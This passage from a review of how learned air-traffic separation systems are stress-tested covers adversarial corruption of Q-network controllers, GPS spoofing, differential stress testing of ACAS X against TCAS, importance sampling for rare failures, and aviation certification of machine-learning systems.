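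The controller uses two deep Q-networks, which estimate the total future reward of each possible action. One scores progress towards the destination, and the other scores safety, with a penalty of 1 for a near mid-air collision and 0.5 for a loss of separation. The controller rules out actions whose safety score is below a threshold, then takes the remaining action with the highest combined score. In 500 test flights through ten routes, 2.0% ended in a near mid-air collision, compared with 11.8% for a single network that learned both goals together, but the flights took longer, averaging 316 steps instead of 217.

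Wang and colleagues then altered the numbers that reached the controller while the real traffic stayed the same. They changed each number only slightly, using the network's own weights to choose changes that would disturb its decision. They first did this at every step, but also tried to achieve the same effect with fewer interventions because constant interference is easier to detect.

The method relies on some decisions mattering much more than others. In open sky, all actions are about equally safe, but shortly before the aircraft meets crossing traffic, one turn may be much safer than the alternatives, and there may be no time to correct a mistake. The gap between the controller's scores for different actions is larger when the choice matters more, so the corruption occurs only when that gap is large.

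Wang and colleagues measured near mid-air collisions, losses of separation, flights that failed to arrive within 1,000 steps, and the average number of steps. Corrupting about 25% of the steps, if they were well chosen, caused as many near mid-air collisions as corrupting all of them. For the other three measures, about 10% was enough. When the steps were chosen at random, about half had to be corrupted before flights became noticeably longer.

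Wang and colleagues could also direct the corruption at either network. When they targeted the safety scores, near mid-air collisions increased but flight times hardly changed. Targeting the progress scores delayed the aircraft and also caused more near mid-air collisions, which they attribute to the extra time the aircraft spent in traffic.

The controller with the best record in ordinary traffic was the most vulnerable to timed corruption, while the performance of three weaker ones barely changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that its accurate safety scores also let the attacker time the corruption accurately. The weaker controllers aren't necessarily robust, because their scores may have been too poor to reveal the critical moments. An attacker with another way of finding those moments might do just as well against them.

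These results are for an attacker who knows the network's weights, so they do not indicate how often accidental errors would cause a near mid-air collision. Random sensor noise would rarely push the controller in the worst direction at the worst time. But the results show that the share of a flight with bad data is a poor measure of danger. A test that spreads errors evenly over the flight could miss a short but dangerous fault.

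Wang and colleagues recommend making such controllers transparent enough to explain while keeping their internals closed to users. Closed internals would hinder an attack that depends on the network's weights, but would not protect against false data in its inputs.

### False positions from satellite navigation

GPS is the primary source of position data for aircraft and air traffic management. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) reports a growing number of spoofing attacks, in which someone transmits counterfeit satellite signals. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) notes that spoofing requires no access to the network. It models the result as a persistent shift in a drone's position, which can be much larger than the subtle changes made by attacks based on a network's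 weights.

Aircraft also broadcast their positions, so an error can spread to their neighbours. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), no globally standardized method can verify these broadcasts quickly enough for commercial avionics, so ACAS X relies on unverified data. The survey describes defences that compare the broadcasts with independent sensors or reject tracks that no aircraft could fly. Recent learned systems often do not address this problem. For example, *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) assumes that aircraft openly share their state.

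Small drones are particularly vulnerable to faulty position data because their traffic management relies on shared GPS positions, without the radar checks available to airliners. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of a policy trained on accurate data. Near mid-air collisions stayed close to zero until an adversary corrupted about a quarter of the policy's observations, then rose steeply.

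*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* examines whether a safety filter can help a trained policy without retraining it. About 65 delivery drones per episode fly along crossing and merging routes and control only their speed. The simulated GPS errors make dangerous neighbours appear farther away and slower to approach than they are. Without a filter, the average number of near mid-air collisions, in which drones are less than 100 metres apart, rose from 0.02 per episode with accurate data to 0.67 with the largest errors.

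Zongo and Wei compare two filters. Both first calculate the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the received data, with neighbours closer and approaching faster than reported. One filter checks the policy's chosen action against a hand-written safety rule in this situation and replaces the action if it breaks the rule. The other gives the worst-case situation to the policy, which then chooses an action.

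Replacing actions brought no measurable improvement, even in the filter's most cautious setting, where it overrode nearly every decision when GPS errors were small. Correcting the observations reduced near mid-air collisions from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02 across the range of error sizes, and from 0.67 to 0.08 with the largest errors. Zongo and Wei explain that the safety rule looks only one second ahead, whereas the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over a longer period, and overriding single actions breaks up these sequences.

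With accurate GPS data, near mid-air collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode when the correction was used. Each figure comes from 100 episodes, so the rise is from two events to eight and could be due to chance. The rise from 0.02 to 0.67, or from two events to 67, is much less likely to be due to chance. The filter also needs a realistic estimate of the largest possible error. If the estimate is too low, the filter gives little protection against large errors, and if it is too high, the drones react to conflicts that do not exist. Zongo and Wei assume that every drone's heading is correct and warn that false headings could defeat the filter.

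This filter adjusts positions that a drone has received, so it cannot replace messages that never arrive. Zongo and colleagues also exclude delays and lost messages from their study. In *Fragility impact of RL based advanced air mobility under gradient attacks*, Panda and Guo (2023) examine randomly dropped messages and deliberately altered observations together. (This is Weisi Guo, not the Wei Guo who developed MAHAST.) They compare the number of conflicts and collisions, and the fuel the drones use, under an ordinary Q-network and a safety-oriented one.

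## Avoidable failures and different kinds of failure

A hostile enough aircraft can defeat any separation system, so a failure in an adversarial test may not be evidence about the system being tested. A failure counts against DD-MARL only if a better system, with the same information and control over speed, could have kept the aircraft apart.

### When no change of speed is enough

In MAHAST's sector, a tested aircraft 30 nautical miles from the crossing arrives in 5.2 minutes at the maximum speed of 346 knots and in 11.5 minutes at the minimum of 156 knots. It can therefore arrive at any time within a 6.3-minute window, which shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance.

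Suppose the two routes cross at right angles, and the tested aircraft on one route and another aircraft on the other are equally far from the crossing, both flying at 250 knots. If both hold their speed, they collide. The other aircraft does hold its speed, so the tested aircraft's best option is to slow to 156 knots at once. The last column shows how close the two aircraft then come.

| Distance to crossing (nautical miles) | Earliest arrival (minutes) | Latest arrival (minutes) | Window (minutes) | Closest approach after slowing (nautical miles) |
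|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.2 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

An aircraft can preserve the 3-mile minimum by slowing down only if it does so at least 9.4 miles from the crossing, a little over two minutes before it would have arrived. Speeding up works only if the aircraft is at least 13.3 miles away. Inside 9.4 miles, no change of speed prevents a loss of separation. These figures assume that aircraft change speed instantly, so real ones would have to act earlier. They also treat calibrated airspeed as ground speed, but aircraft at cruising altitude fly faster than their calibrated airspeed, so the actual times would be shorter.

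The other aircraft in this example is not hostile. If DD-MARL had data on it from 30 miles out and still lost separation, the fault would be DD-MARL's, unless other traffic had prevented it from slowing down.

An adversary can make a failure unavoidable. Suppose it starts at the same distance from the crossing as the tested aircraft and copies each of that aircraft's speed changes one decision later. In the 12 seconds between decisions, one aircraft can gain at most 0.63 miles on the other, so when one reaches the crossing, the other is within 0.63 miles of it. This happens whatever the tested aircraft does and however early it acts, so the failure is not evidence about the quality of DD-MARL.

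When both aircraft are on a single route, a tested aircraft that starts 5 miles behind an adversary can stay more than 4 miles behind by copying its speed changes, however sharply the adversary slows. An adversary coming from behind is harder to escape, because speeding up works only if the route ahead is clear. Losses of separation behind a slowing adversary are therefore mostly avoidable, but those at the crossing may not be. MAHAST's published counts combine the two.

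Even at the crossing, whether a loss of separation is avoidable depends largely on where the aircraft start. An adversary 60 miles from the crossing needs at least 10.4 minutes to reach it, and a tested aircraft 30 miles away can pass through in about half that time. If these two lost separation in otherwise empty airspace, DD-MARL could have prevented it.

### Comparing two systems in the same encounter

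Differential stress testing looks for encounters in which the system under test fails and a baseline system does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS. They ran two copies of the simulator in parallel, one with each system, and rewarded the adversary for making the outcomes differ. Over a whole run, the adversary maximizes

R·F₁ − d₁·(1 − F₁) − R·F₂ + d₂·(1 − F₂) + Σ (log p₁ + log p₂)

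Here F₁ is 1 if the ACAS X run ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and 0 otherwise, d₁ is the miss distance in that run, and p₁ is the probability of each disturbance. F₂, d₂ and p₂ are the same quantities for TCAS, and R is a fixed bonus.

Suppose the failure bonus R is 10,000 and distances are in feet, ignoring probabilities. If ACAS X fails and TCAS keeps the aircraft 2,000 feet apart, the adversary scores 12,000. If neither fails, and ACAS X keeps them 1,000 feet apart and TCAS 2,000, it scores 1,000. If both fail, the bonuses cancel and it scores nothing. A last-second swerve that no system could avoid makes both fail, so the adversary isn't rewarded for finding one.

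Both simulators receive the same random seeds, so the pilots behave identically until the two systems give different advice. After that, the aircraft are in different positions, and the same seed can produce different manoeuvres. TCAS therefore did not always face exactly the traffic in which ACAS X failed, so its success is good evidence, but not proof, that the failure was avoidable.

The search covered 2,700 starting situations for two aircraft and took three hours of processor time for each. Lee and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring paths for each situation. These 27,000 paths included 28 NMACs with ACAS X, from 10 of the starting situations. When *Adaptive Stress Testing* reversed the roles and searched for failures of TCAS, it found 39 NMACs from 22 starting situations.

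*Adaptive Stress Testing* emphasizes the rise from 28 to 39, but paths from the same starting situation may be close variants. The comparison of 10 with 22 is more reliable. If the two systems were equally easy to defeat, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. This comparison also agrees with much larger random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of an NMAC by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters.

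The individual cases are more useful to an engineer than the totals. In one, two aircraft were closing vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued both pilots an advisory to level off, but they could not respond before the aircraft crossed in altitude. ACAS X then issued a stronger advisory in the same direction, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no advisory, and the aircraft passed safely.

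In two other examples, TCAS prevented the NMAC by warning the pilots earlier. ACAS X is designed to wait longer, and in one large set of simulated encounters it issued about half as many alerts as TCAS. These failures were avoidable, but earlier warnings would have meant more alerts. One of the two encounters also began from positions that real aircraft might never reach.

The TCAS failures had different causes. In one encounter, TCAS advised the aircraft to cross in altitude, then reversed its advice shortly before they crossed, although the original advice would probably have worked. In another, its advisories combined with the pilots' delays to make the aircraft cross in altitude three times. ACAS X acted slightly earlier in that encounter and did not change its advice. *Adaptive Stress Testing* suggests that this may be because ACAS X tracked the other aircraft's altitude better.

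A baseline can show that a failure was avoidable but not that it was unavoidable, because a third system might succeed when ACAS X and TCAS both fail.

### Limiting the adversary

A tester can also forbid the most extreme behavior. In their search for ACAS X failures, Lee and colleagues added a heavy penalty for pilots who accelerate hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X developers already knew about such failures and wanted to see others.

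In a 2023 thesis on road vehicles, Zhou applied the idea to several adversaries at once, using constraints to regulate how aggressively they drive. The aim was to produce more realistic and more instructive accidents. Zhou reports that training several adversaries together uncovers complex accidents that are hard to produce with a single learner as the number of road users grows, although it needs more computation.

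Suppose the adversary in the crossing is limited to speeds between 220 and 280 knots, while the tested aircraft keeps its full range. From 30 miles out, the adversary must reach the crossing point within 8.2 minutes. The tested aircraft can slow to 156 knots and arrive after 11.5 minutes, which keeps the two at least 7.1 miles apart. Copying the tested aircraft no longer works for the adversary, so a loss of separation here would count against DD-MARL if no other traffic was in the way.

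The range has to be realistic as well as narrow. If real aircraft sometimes slow to 180 knots, a test with a minimum speed of 220 knots will miss the failures caused by flying that slowly.

Adversaries can also be limited by which outcomes count as success. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) train an adversarial car that succeeds only if other vehicles come dangerously close to one another while it stays safe, so it can't succeed by ramming them. The equivalent for MAHAST would be to reward adversaries only for losses of separation between two tested aircraft, and to penalize them for losing separation themselves.

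This condition doesn't guarantee that the failures are avoidable. An adversary that slows down just before the crossing could leave the aircraft behind it with no good choice. But the tested system would at least control both aircraft that lose separation.

### Two control runs that MAHAST lacks

Guo and colleagues' random baselines show whether the search works, but not whether DD-MARL was at fault for a failure. Two further experiments would help determine fault.

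A run in the same sector, with the standard speed limits and no adversaries, would help show how many losses of separation the adversary caused. With a single trained adversary, pairs of tested aircraft lost separation about 18 times in 200 episodes. If DD-MARL performed as well as it did in Brittain and Wei's tests, 200 episodes without an adversary would contain about one such loss, and the adversary would have caused nearly all the others. If the run produced 15 or 20, the adversary would have had little to do with them.

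The other experiment is to put a different separation system, such as an attention-based successor of DD-MARL or a simple set of rules, in the same hostile traffic. If that system lost far fewer aircraft, DD-MARL's failures would have been largely avoidable.

The tester has to decide what "the same hostile traffic" means. One option is to record the adversary's speed changes and replay them against the new system. But if the adversary matched DD-MARL's arrival at the crossing, the replay repeats that timing, and the new system may escape just by flying at a different speed. The replay would then classify the adversary's successes as avoidable, although no system could have avoided them in live flight.

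The tester could instead let the trained adversary respond to the new system. This removes the problem with recordings but favours the new system, because the adversary was trained only against DD-MARL. For the fairest comparison, the tester would train a new adversary against each system, with the same number of episodes, and repeat the training several times.

### Other policies without hostility

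Neighbouring aircraft can follow unfamiliar rules without being trained to cause failures. In May 2026, *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* described a simulation in which two delivery companies share the airspace over a suburb of Dallas. Each company flies ten drones and controls only their speed. The drones follow fixed routes of about 10 kilometres, with two merging points and an intersection. The researchers count a near mid-air collision (NMAC) when two drones come within 100 metres of each other, and remove both from the simulation.

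Each company uses either a learned policy or a set of rules. The rules account for merging traffic, crossing traffic and the drone behind, which makes them a stronger baseline than the usual ones. The companies train their learned policies separately, with PPO and an attention network, and do not share them. Companies may fly different drones. The stronger type has a top speed of 45 metres per second and detects other drones from 1,000 metres, compared with 30 metres per second and 750 metres for the weaker type.

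| Drones | Company A | Company B | NMACs per episode | Drones that finished (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong, B weak | Random | Random | 7.99 | 3.96 |
| A strong, B weak | Rules | Rules | 0.77 | 18.53 |
| A strong, B weak | Learned | Learned | 0.22 | 19.55 |
| A strong, B weak | Learned | Rules | 0.006 | 19.98 |
| Both strong | Rules | Rules | 0.53 | 19.42 |
| Both strong | Learned | Learned | 0.30 | 19.79 |
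| Both strong | Learned | Rules | 0.14 | 19.90 |

This study includes the kind of comparison MAHAST lacks. In the test where the companies flew different drones, company A switched from rules to a learned policy while company B kept the same aircraft, routes and rules. NMACs fell from 0.77 per episode to 0.006, about one every 170 episodes, so nearly all of the earlier ones must have been avoidable. NMACs between two of company B's own drones also fell, from 0.26 to 0.001, apparently because company A's new policy made the traffic easier for everyone.

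A learned policy also did better alongside rules than alongside another learned policy, possibly because it can adapt to fixed rules, whereas two learners have to keep adapting to each other. When both companies used learned policies but flew different drones, three quarters of the remaining NMACs involved one drone from each company.

These results don't necessarily contradict MAHAST, where an aircraft that merely changed speed at random lost separation in about half of the episodes. Every learned policy here trained alongside the fleet it would later meet, while DD-MARL had trained only with copies of itself. The study doesn't test a learned policy against a fleet it has never encountered, although that would be closer to the MAHAST test and more likely when a new company starts flying.

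The learned policies were also slower. When both fleets had strong drones, deliveries took about seven and a half minutes each with two learned fleets, compared with five with two rule-based fleets.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. With strong drones and two learned policies, 0.30 NMACs per episode should remove 0.6 drones, but only 0.21 failed to finish. According to the text, most of the remaining NMACs between the learned fleets occur at the merging points, but in the results table for different drones, all of them occur at the intersection. The number of drones that finished does fit the large drop from 0.77 to 0.006 well.

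### The same failure many times over

A long list of avoidable failures may contain only one fault. Suppose that, early in training, an adversary can either slow down in front of a follower, which works 60% of the time, or time its arrival at the crossing, which works 50% of the time. The critic's prediction lies between these two rates, so PPO makes slowing down more likely and the crossing manoeuvre less likely. After enough updates, the adversary hardly ever tries the crossing manoeuvre, although it was nearly as dangerous.

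The reward does not discourage repeating a failure, because the hundredth copy earns as much as the first. In the original form of adaptive stress testing, the likelihood term narrows the search further. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing*, once the search has found a failure, it only tries to make the path more probable.

MAHAST's random roles make the failures somewhat more varied, since an adversary at the back of the queue has no follower to slow down in front of. But the failed-aircraft count doesn't measure this variety. A trained adversary that succeeded in 184 of 200 episodes may have found only one weakness or many different ones.

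The simplest remedy is to group the failures afterwards. Lee and colleagues did this by hand for ACAS X, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* refers to an automatic method they developed later. For MAHAST, a tester could describe each failure by a few features, such as whether it happened at the crossing, how fast the aircraft were closing and how often the adversary changed speed. A program could then group failures with similar values.

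The groups of failures depend on the features used to sort them, and failures that look alike may have different causes. Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* that a driving system can fail through a fault in one module or through interactions between perception, planning and control. Grouping also can't reveal a failure that the adversary never tried.

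### Searching for variety

A search can be designed from the start to find different kinds of failure. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) do this for simulated football with a method called MADRID. They tested TiZero, a learned policy that controls ten players and had trained for 45 days. MADRID searches for starting positions from which TiZero plays badly and checks whether a different policy would have done better.

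It divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. For each cell, it stores the worst starting position found so far for each of 51 reference policies, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programmed opponents. The search repeats these steps:

1. Pick a stored position and move the players and the ball slightly at random.
2. Let the reference policy play against TiZero from there, and let TiZero play against itself.
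3. Calculate the regret, which is the reference policy's result minus TiZero's. A goal scored counts as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0.
4. Store the new position if its regret is higher than that of the position already in its cell.

MADRID compares a failure near one goal only with others in the same cell, so it can't replace a failure found in midfield. High regret also suggests that the failure was avoidable, as in differential stress testing. If the reference policy scores from a position where TiZero doesn't, TiZero could have played better. In about 90% of the positions MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero.

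From random starting positions, TiZero was better than all the reference policies, so ordinary tests would have missed these weaknesses. It failed in clearly different ways, passing to offside players, scoring own goals, failing to tackle slow-running opponents, and shooting from narrow angles. The regret values are probably somewhat too high, because each is an average of only four games and the search keeps the highest.

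A version for aircraft could sort traffic situations by the difference in arrival times at the crossing and by the number of aircraft nearby, and use a rule-based system as the reference policy. A single search would then collect several kinds of avoidable failures.

Ma (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-agent System Testing with Diversity-Guided Exploration and Adaptive Critical State Exploitation*, reports a similar benefit from rewarding variety. In a cooperative navigation task and the video game StarCraft II, the search found between 50% and 500% more failure patterns than the methods it was compared with. These percentages can be misleading when the counts are small, since going from one pattern to six is a 500% increase.

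The driving study by Chang and colleagues shows why the number of failures is a poor measure of variety. They compared a reinforcement learning adversary with cross-entropy sampling, which tries many manoeuvres at random and gradually concentrates on those that come closest to a failure. The system under test controlled the speed and lane changes of the other cars. In a single-lane convoy, sampling found an average of 528 failures in 1,000 simulations, compared with 104 for reinforcement learning, but the 104 were spread more evenly over the possible types of crash by both of the study's coverage measures.

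The result was different on a road with several lanes, where reinforcement learning found more failures than sampling (155 compared with 118) but was better on only one of the two coverage measures. Its simulations also took more than three times as long, so sampling found about two and a half times as many failures per hour of simulation.

Chang and colleagues also conclude that the reinforcement learning adversary finds more realistic failures, because on average it drove more like an ordinary car. The evidence for this is weak, since in both settings the difference between the methods was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same method.

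## How probable the failures are, and what approval requires

A search can find hundreds of varied failures without showing how often any of them would happen in real traffic. For example, the 92% success rate of MAHAST's single trained adversary applies only when such an aircraft is present. The failure rate in service also depends on how often one appears, and one may never appear.

Suppose that one aircraft in 10,000 changes speed at random, like MAHAST's untrained adversaries. About one in 330 groups of 30 aircraft would then contain such an aircraft. It would lose separation about half the time, so roughly one group in 640 would have a loss of separation that it caused. If only one aircraft in a million flew this way, the rate would fall to one group in 64,000, but MAHAST's results would be the same.

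### Weighting each failure

The direct way to estimate a failure probability is to simulate ordinary traffic and count. Let x stand for everything that a simulated run leaves to chance, and p(x) for its probability in ordinary traffic. Let f(x) be 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The Monte Carlo estimate from n runs is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from p

Plain Monte Carlo estimates the failure probability as the share of n simulated runs that fail. If failures are much rarer than one in n, the estimate is usually zero. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) warns that this method can severely underestimate how often a learned agent fails and lead developers to deploy unsafe agents. If none of the n runs fails, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n, because a higher probability would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. Ten million runs without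 a failure therefore support a limit of about 3 in 10 million, but no lower.

Importance sampling draws the runs from a different distribution, q, which makes failures common. It then corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q

For example, an aircraft makes three decisions before a crossing. In ordinary traffic it slows sharply with probability 0.01 each time, and it loses separation if it does so at least twice. The tester raises the probability to 0.5 and simulates 800 runs. On average, they produce these failures:

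| Sharp slowdowns | p of each sequence | q of each sequence | Weight p/q | Failures in 800 runs | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.000099 | 0.125 | 0.000792 | 300 | 0.2376 |
| Three | 0.000001 | 0.125 | 0.000008 | 100 | 0.0008 |

Half of the 800 runs fail, but the weights of the failed runs add up to only 0.2384. Dividing by 800 gives a failure probability of 0.000298 in ordinary traffic. Plain sampling would find about one failure in every four batches of 800 runs.

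The distribution q must be able to produce every failure that could happen under p. Suppose the tester always makes the aircraft slow sharply at the first decision. The sequence "hold speed, slow, slow" then never occurs, so the estimate settles at 0.000199, a third too low, and more runs would not reveal the error.

### From a failure policy to a probability

Lipkis and Agogino build q from a trained failure policy. At each step, the simulator draws an ordinary disturbance, such as a gust of wind. In 95% of steps it then adds the push that the policy recommends, and in the other 5% it leaves the disturbance alone. For disturbances that average zero, this gives

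q(x) = ε p(x) + (1 − ε) p(x − π(s))

where π(s) is the policy's recommended push in state s and ε is 0.05. The runs scatter around the likeliest path to failure instead of repeating it exactly. The estimate therefore covers the many similar paths that the probability density of a single path ignores.

Leaving 5% of steps unaltered also caps the weight, p/q, at 20 for any one step. These weights multiply over a run, so after ten steps the cap is 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, which gives little protection on its own.

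Lipkis and Agogino tried the method on a small aircraft that approaches a runway in ten steps while gusts push it sideways. A failure is a landing more than 1 unit from the centreline. The starting position has a standard deviation of 0.1 and each gust a standard deviation of 0.03. The system under test takes no corrective action, so it is a poor stand-in for a real controller, but a formula gives its exact probability of failure, about 4.0 × 10⁻¹³.

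They trained the policy for 25,000 episodes and then sampled 10 million more. The estimated failure probability was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low. Plain sampling would produce one failure in about 2.5 × 10¹² runs on average, and would need about eight times as many runs to match that standard error.

This is far more efficient, but the estimate is still rough. The interval of three standard errors on either side runs from zero to 7.4 × 10⁻¹³. Lipkis and Agogino call the error quite high and suggest taking more samples.

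The starting positions probably explain much of the error. The published algorithm biases the gusts but draws the starting positions from their ordinary distribution. With these parameters, about 70% of failures begin more than 0.5 units (five standard deviations) from the centreline. Only about six in ten million ordinary starts are that extreme, so a few runs largely determine the estimate. Drawing extreme starts more often, and weighting them as the gusts are weighted, should reduce the error. A test with air traffic would have the same problem if its failures usually began from unusual spacing between aircraft.

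### Failures that the policy never learned

A failure policy recommends one disturbance in each state, so from any starting point it leads towards only the most likely failure. Suppose that in some traffic arrangement, three failures in a million runs happen because an aircraft slows in front of its follower, and two in a million happen because an aircraft reaches the crossing at a bad moment. A perfectly trained policy always leads towards the first kind, so the estimated failure probability will usually be near 3 in a million, although the true total is 5 in a million.

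Because of the unaltered steps, the crossing failure can still appear in the samples, but only very rarely and with an enormous weight. Most estimates will therefore be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high.

The policy can learn several kinds of failure if different starting points favour different ones. On the runway, it learned to push the aircraft towards the nearer edge, so it covered failures on both sides. Lipkis and Agogino prove that, with enough training and a large enough network, the policy would capture every kind of failure that overlaps with the starting states, but they describe such arguments as largely theoretical.

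In practice, they found that a partly trained policy consistently underestimates the probability of failure, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety case. They recommend checking that training has converged and using plain sampling to set an upper limit on that probability. For the runway, 10 million runs without a failure would give a limit almost a million times higher than their estimate.

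*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* also suggests learning first from the failures of related but less robust agents when an agent's own failures are too rare to learn from. A tester of DD-MARL could start with copies saved early in its training, when losses of separation were still common.

Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, replaced the weights with Markov chain Monte Carlo. This algorithm starts from a failure that the search has found and repeats these steps:

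1. Change the disturbances slightly at random and run the simulation again.
2. Reject the change if the new run does not fail.
3. If it does fail, accept the change whenever the new run is at least as probable as the old one. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the new run's probability divided by the old one's.

Over many repetitions, the algorithm produces different failures in their natural proportions. A related procedure estimates the total probability of failure by moving gradually from ordinary runs to failures. It works with logarithms, so any error multiplies the estimate by some factor and cannot make it negative.

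In one test, a drone with a failed control system drifted up and down, and the true probability that it would drop too far was 9.9 × 10⁻¹². The estimate was 8.6 × 10⁻¹², with a standard error of about a factor of 1.8. In the other test, a hovering drone had a controller that worked except for a deliberate sign error, which left diagonal corridors where it did not correct the drone's position. PPO learned to push the drone out along these corridors in about 10,000 trials, while ten million ordinary runs produced no failure.

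The second test is closer to a real software fault, but Lipkis and Agogino do not report a failure probability for it. Both of their published estimates therefore concern vehicles that take no action to avoid failure. A separation system reacts to every disturbance, and its flights involve many more decisions. Lipkis and Agogino warn that importance sampling tends to get worse over longer runs.

### A model of uncooperative aircraft

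All of these methods need p, a model of how probable each disturbance is. MAHAST has no realistic model of p, since its reward doesn't depend on how likely a manoeuvre is. Its random adversary defines a probability for every sequence of speed changes, but it picks a new speed action every 12 seconds, whereas real aircraft often hold their speed for long periods.

Failures are common under this random model, so the rare-event methods are unnecessary there. MAHAST mainly lacks data on how often aircraft stop cooperating, how long this lasts and what they do in the meantime. The static solver would also need data on how often its dangerous speed limits occur. A minimum of 280 knots with a maximum of 300 may never occur in practice.

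The model also has to capture how one decision affects the next. Suppose an aircraft slows sharply at 1% of its decisions. If the decisions were independent, the probability of five sharp slowdowns in a row would be 1 in 10 billion. If an aircraft that has just slowed does so again 90% of the time, the probability is about 1 in 150. Lipkis and Agogino warn that ignoring even a small correlation of this kind can make a real failure impossible to find by plain sampling.

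Testers could estimate some of these numbers from radar recordings of aircraft that lost radio contact or departed from their assigned speed. A deliberate attacker is harder to model because past traffic is little help in predicting how often attacks will happen. Testers could instead report the risk under several assumptions about that frequency. The 2025 method suits this because testers can reuse a trained failure policy when they change the probability model and repeat the sampling.

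### How collision avoidance systems are approved

Encounter models, which are probabilistic models of how aircraft behave when they are close together, already exist for collision avoidance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes them as part of how TCAS and ACAS X gained approval. Researchers built the ones for ACAS X from nine months of US radar tracks.

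These models often consist of two Bayesian networks, which are statistical models of how variables depend on one another. The first generates a starting situation, reflecting patterns such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. The second generates each later moment from the one before it. Some models generate both aircraft together because instructions from air traffic control link their movements. Others generate each aircraft separately, to represent pilots who navigate by sight without a controller's intervention. There may be too little data on new types of aircraft, in which case researchers have to rely on expert judgement.

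The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the system divided by the probability without it. In earlier simulations, TCAS reduced the estimated risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.13) if one aircraft carried it, and about 62 (a risk ratio of about 0.016) if both did and their pilots followed its advice. Developers also count unnecessary alerts, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often.

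A risk ratio suits collision avoidance because simulators can run the same encounters with the system switched off. A learned separation system would take over human controllers' work, so it would be more useful to compare it with a controller handling the same traffic.

Developers estimate the NMAC probability with Monte Carlo simulation or importance sampling, and use stress tests to look for weaknesses. Researchers have also applied formal verification to neural networks that compress the ACAS X lookup table. For example, they checked whether a network always advises upward movement when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. Such checks are far easier than proving that a whole sector of interacting aircraft will stay separated.

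In flight tests of the airliner version of ACAS X, the developers flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct the system and check their simulators. Katz and colleagues state that such tests are not meant to prove that the system is safe enough. Even 279 encounters without a failure would only support an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate per encounter. Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months in normal operations, which showed that its traffic alerts and tracking needed adjustment. Jet airliners have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, so no trial flight programme could measure the system's effect on that rate.

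Before approval, regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers agree on a performance standard through the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. For ACAS X, this standard includes the decision logic as computer code. The FAA or its European counterpart then approves each manufacturer's equipment and its installation on each type of aircraft. Once in service, the system broadcasts every advisory it gives, and researchers and regulators use records of these broadcasts to look for problems.

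### Rules for learned systems

This process has so far dealt with rules and lookup tables. Katz and colleagues expect that systems containing neural networks will need new processes. The usual way to assure aviation software is to break its requirements into smaller ones and check that the design meets each one. A neural network has no such chain of requirements, because its behavior comes from training. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

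The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* likewise treats systems that learn their behavior as a new challenge. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The FAA warns that a learning system may become less safe than it was when first assessed. DD-MARL is a learned system, since Brittain and Wei froze its network before testing. Its test results therefore remain valid for longer, but any retraining would produce a new network that needs its own tests.

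*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, finds that it is still uncertain how to certify these systems, including those for collision avoidance. It recommends new standards written for AI and more research on monitoring systems while they operate.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along with its proposals. EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels:

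| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Works with a person and may act automatically under that person's oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

DD-MARL chooses speeds without asking anyone. It would be at level 2 if a controller supervised it and at level 3 otherwise.

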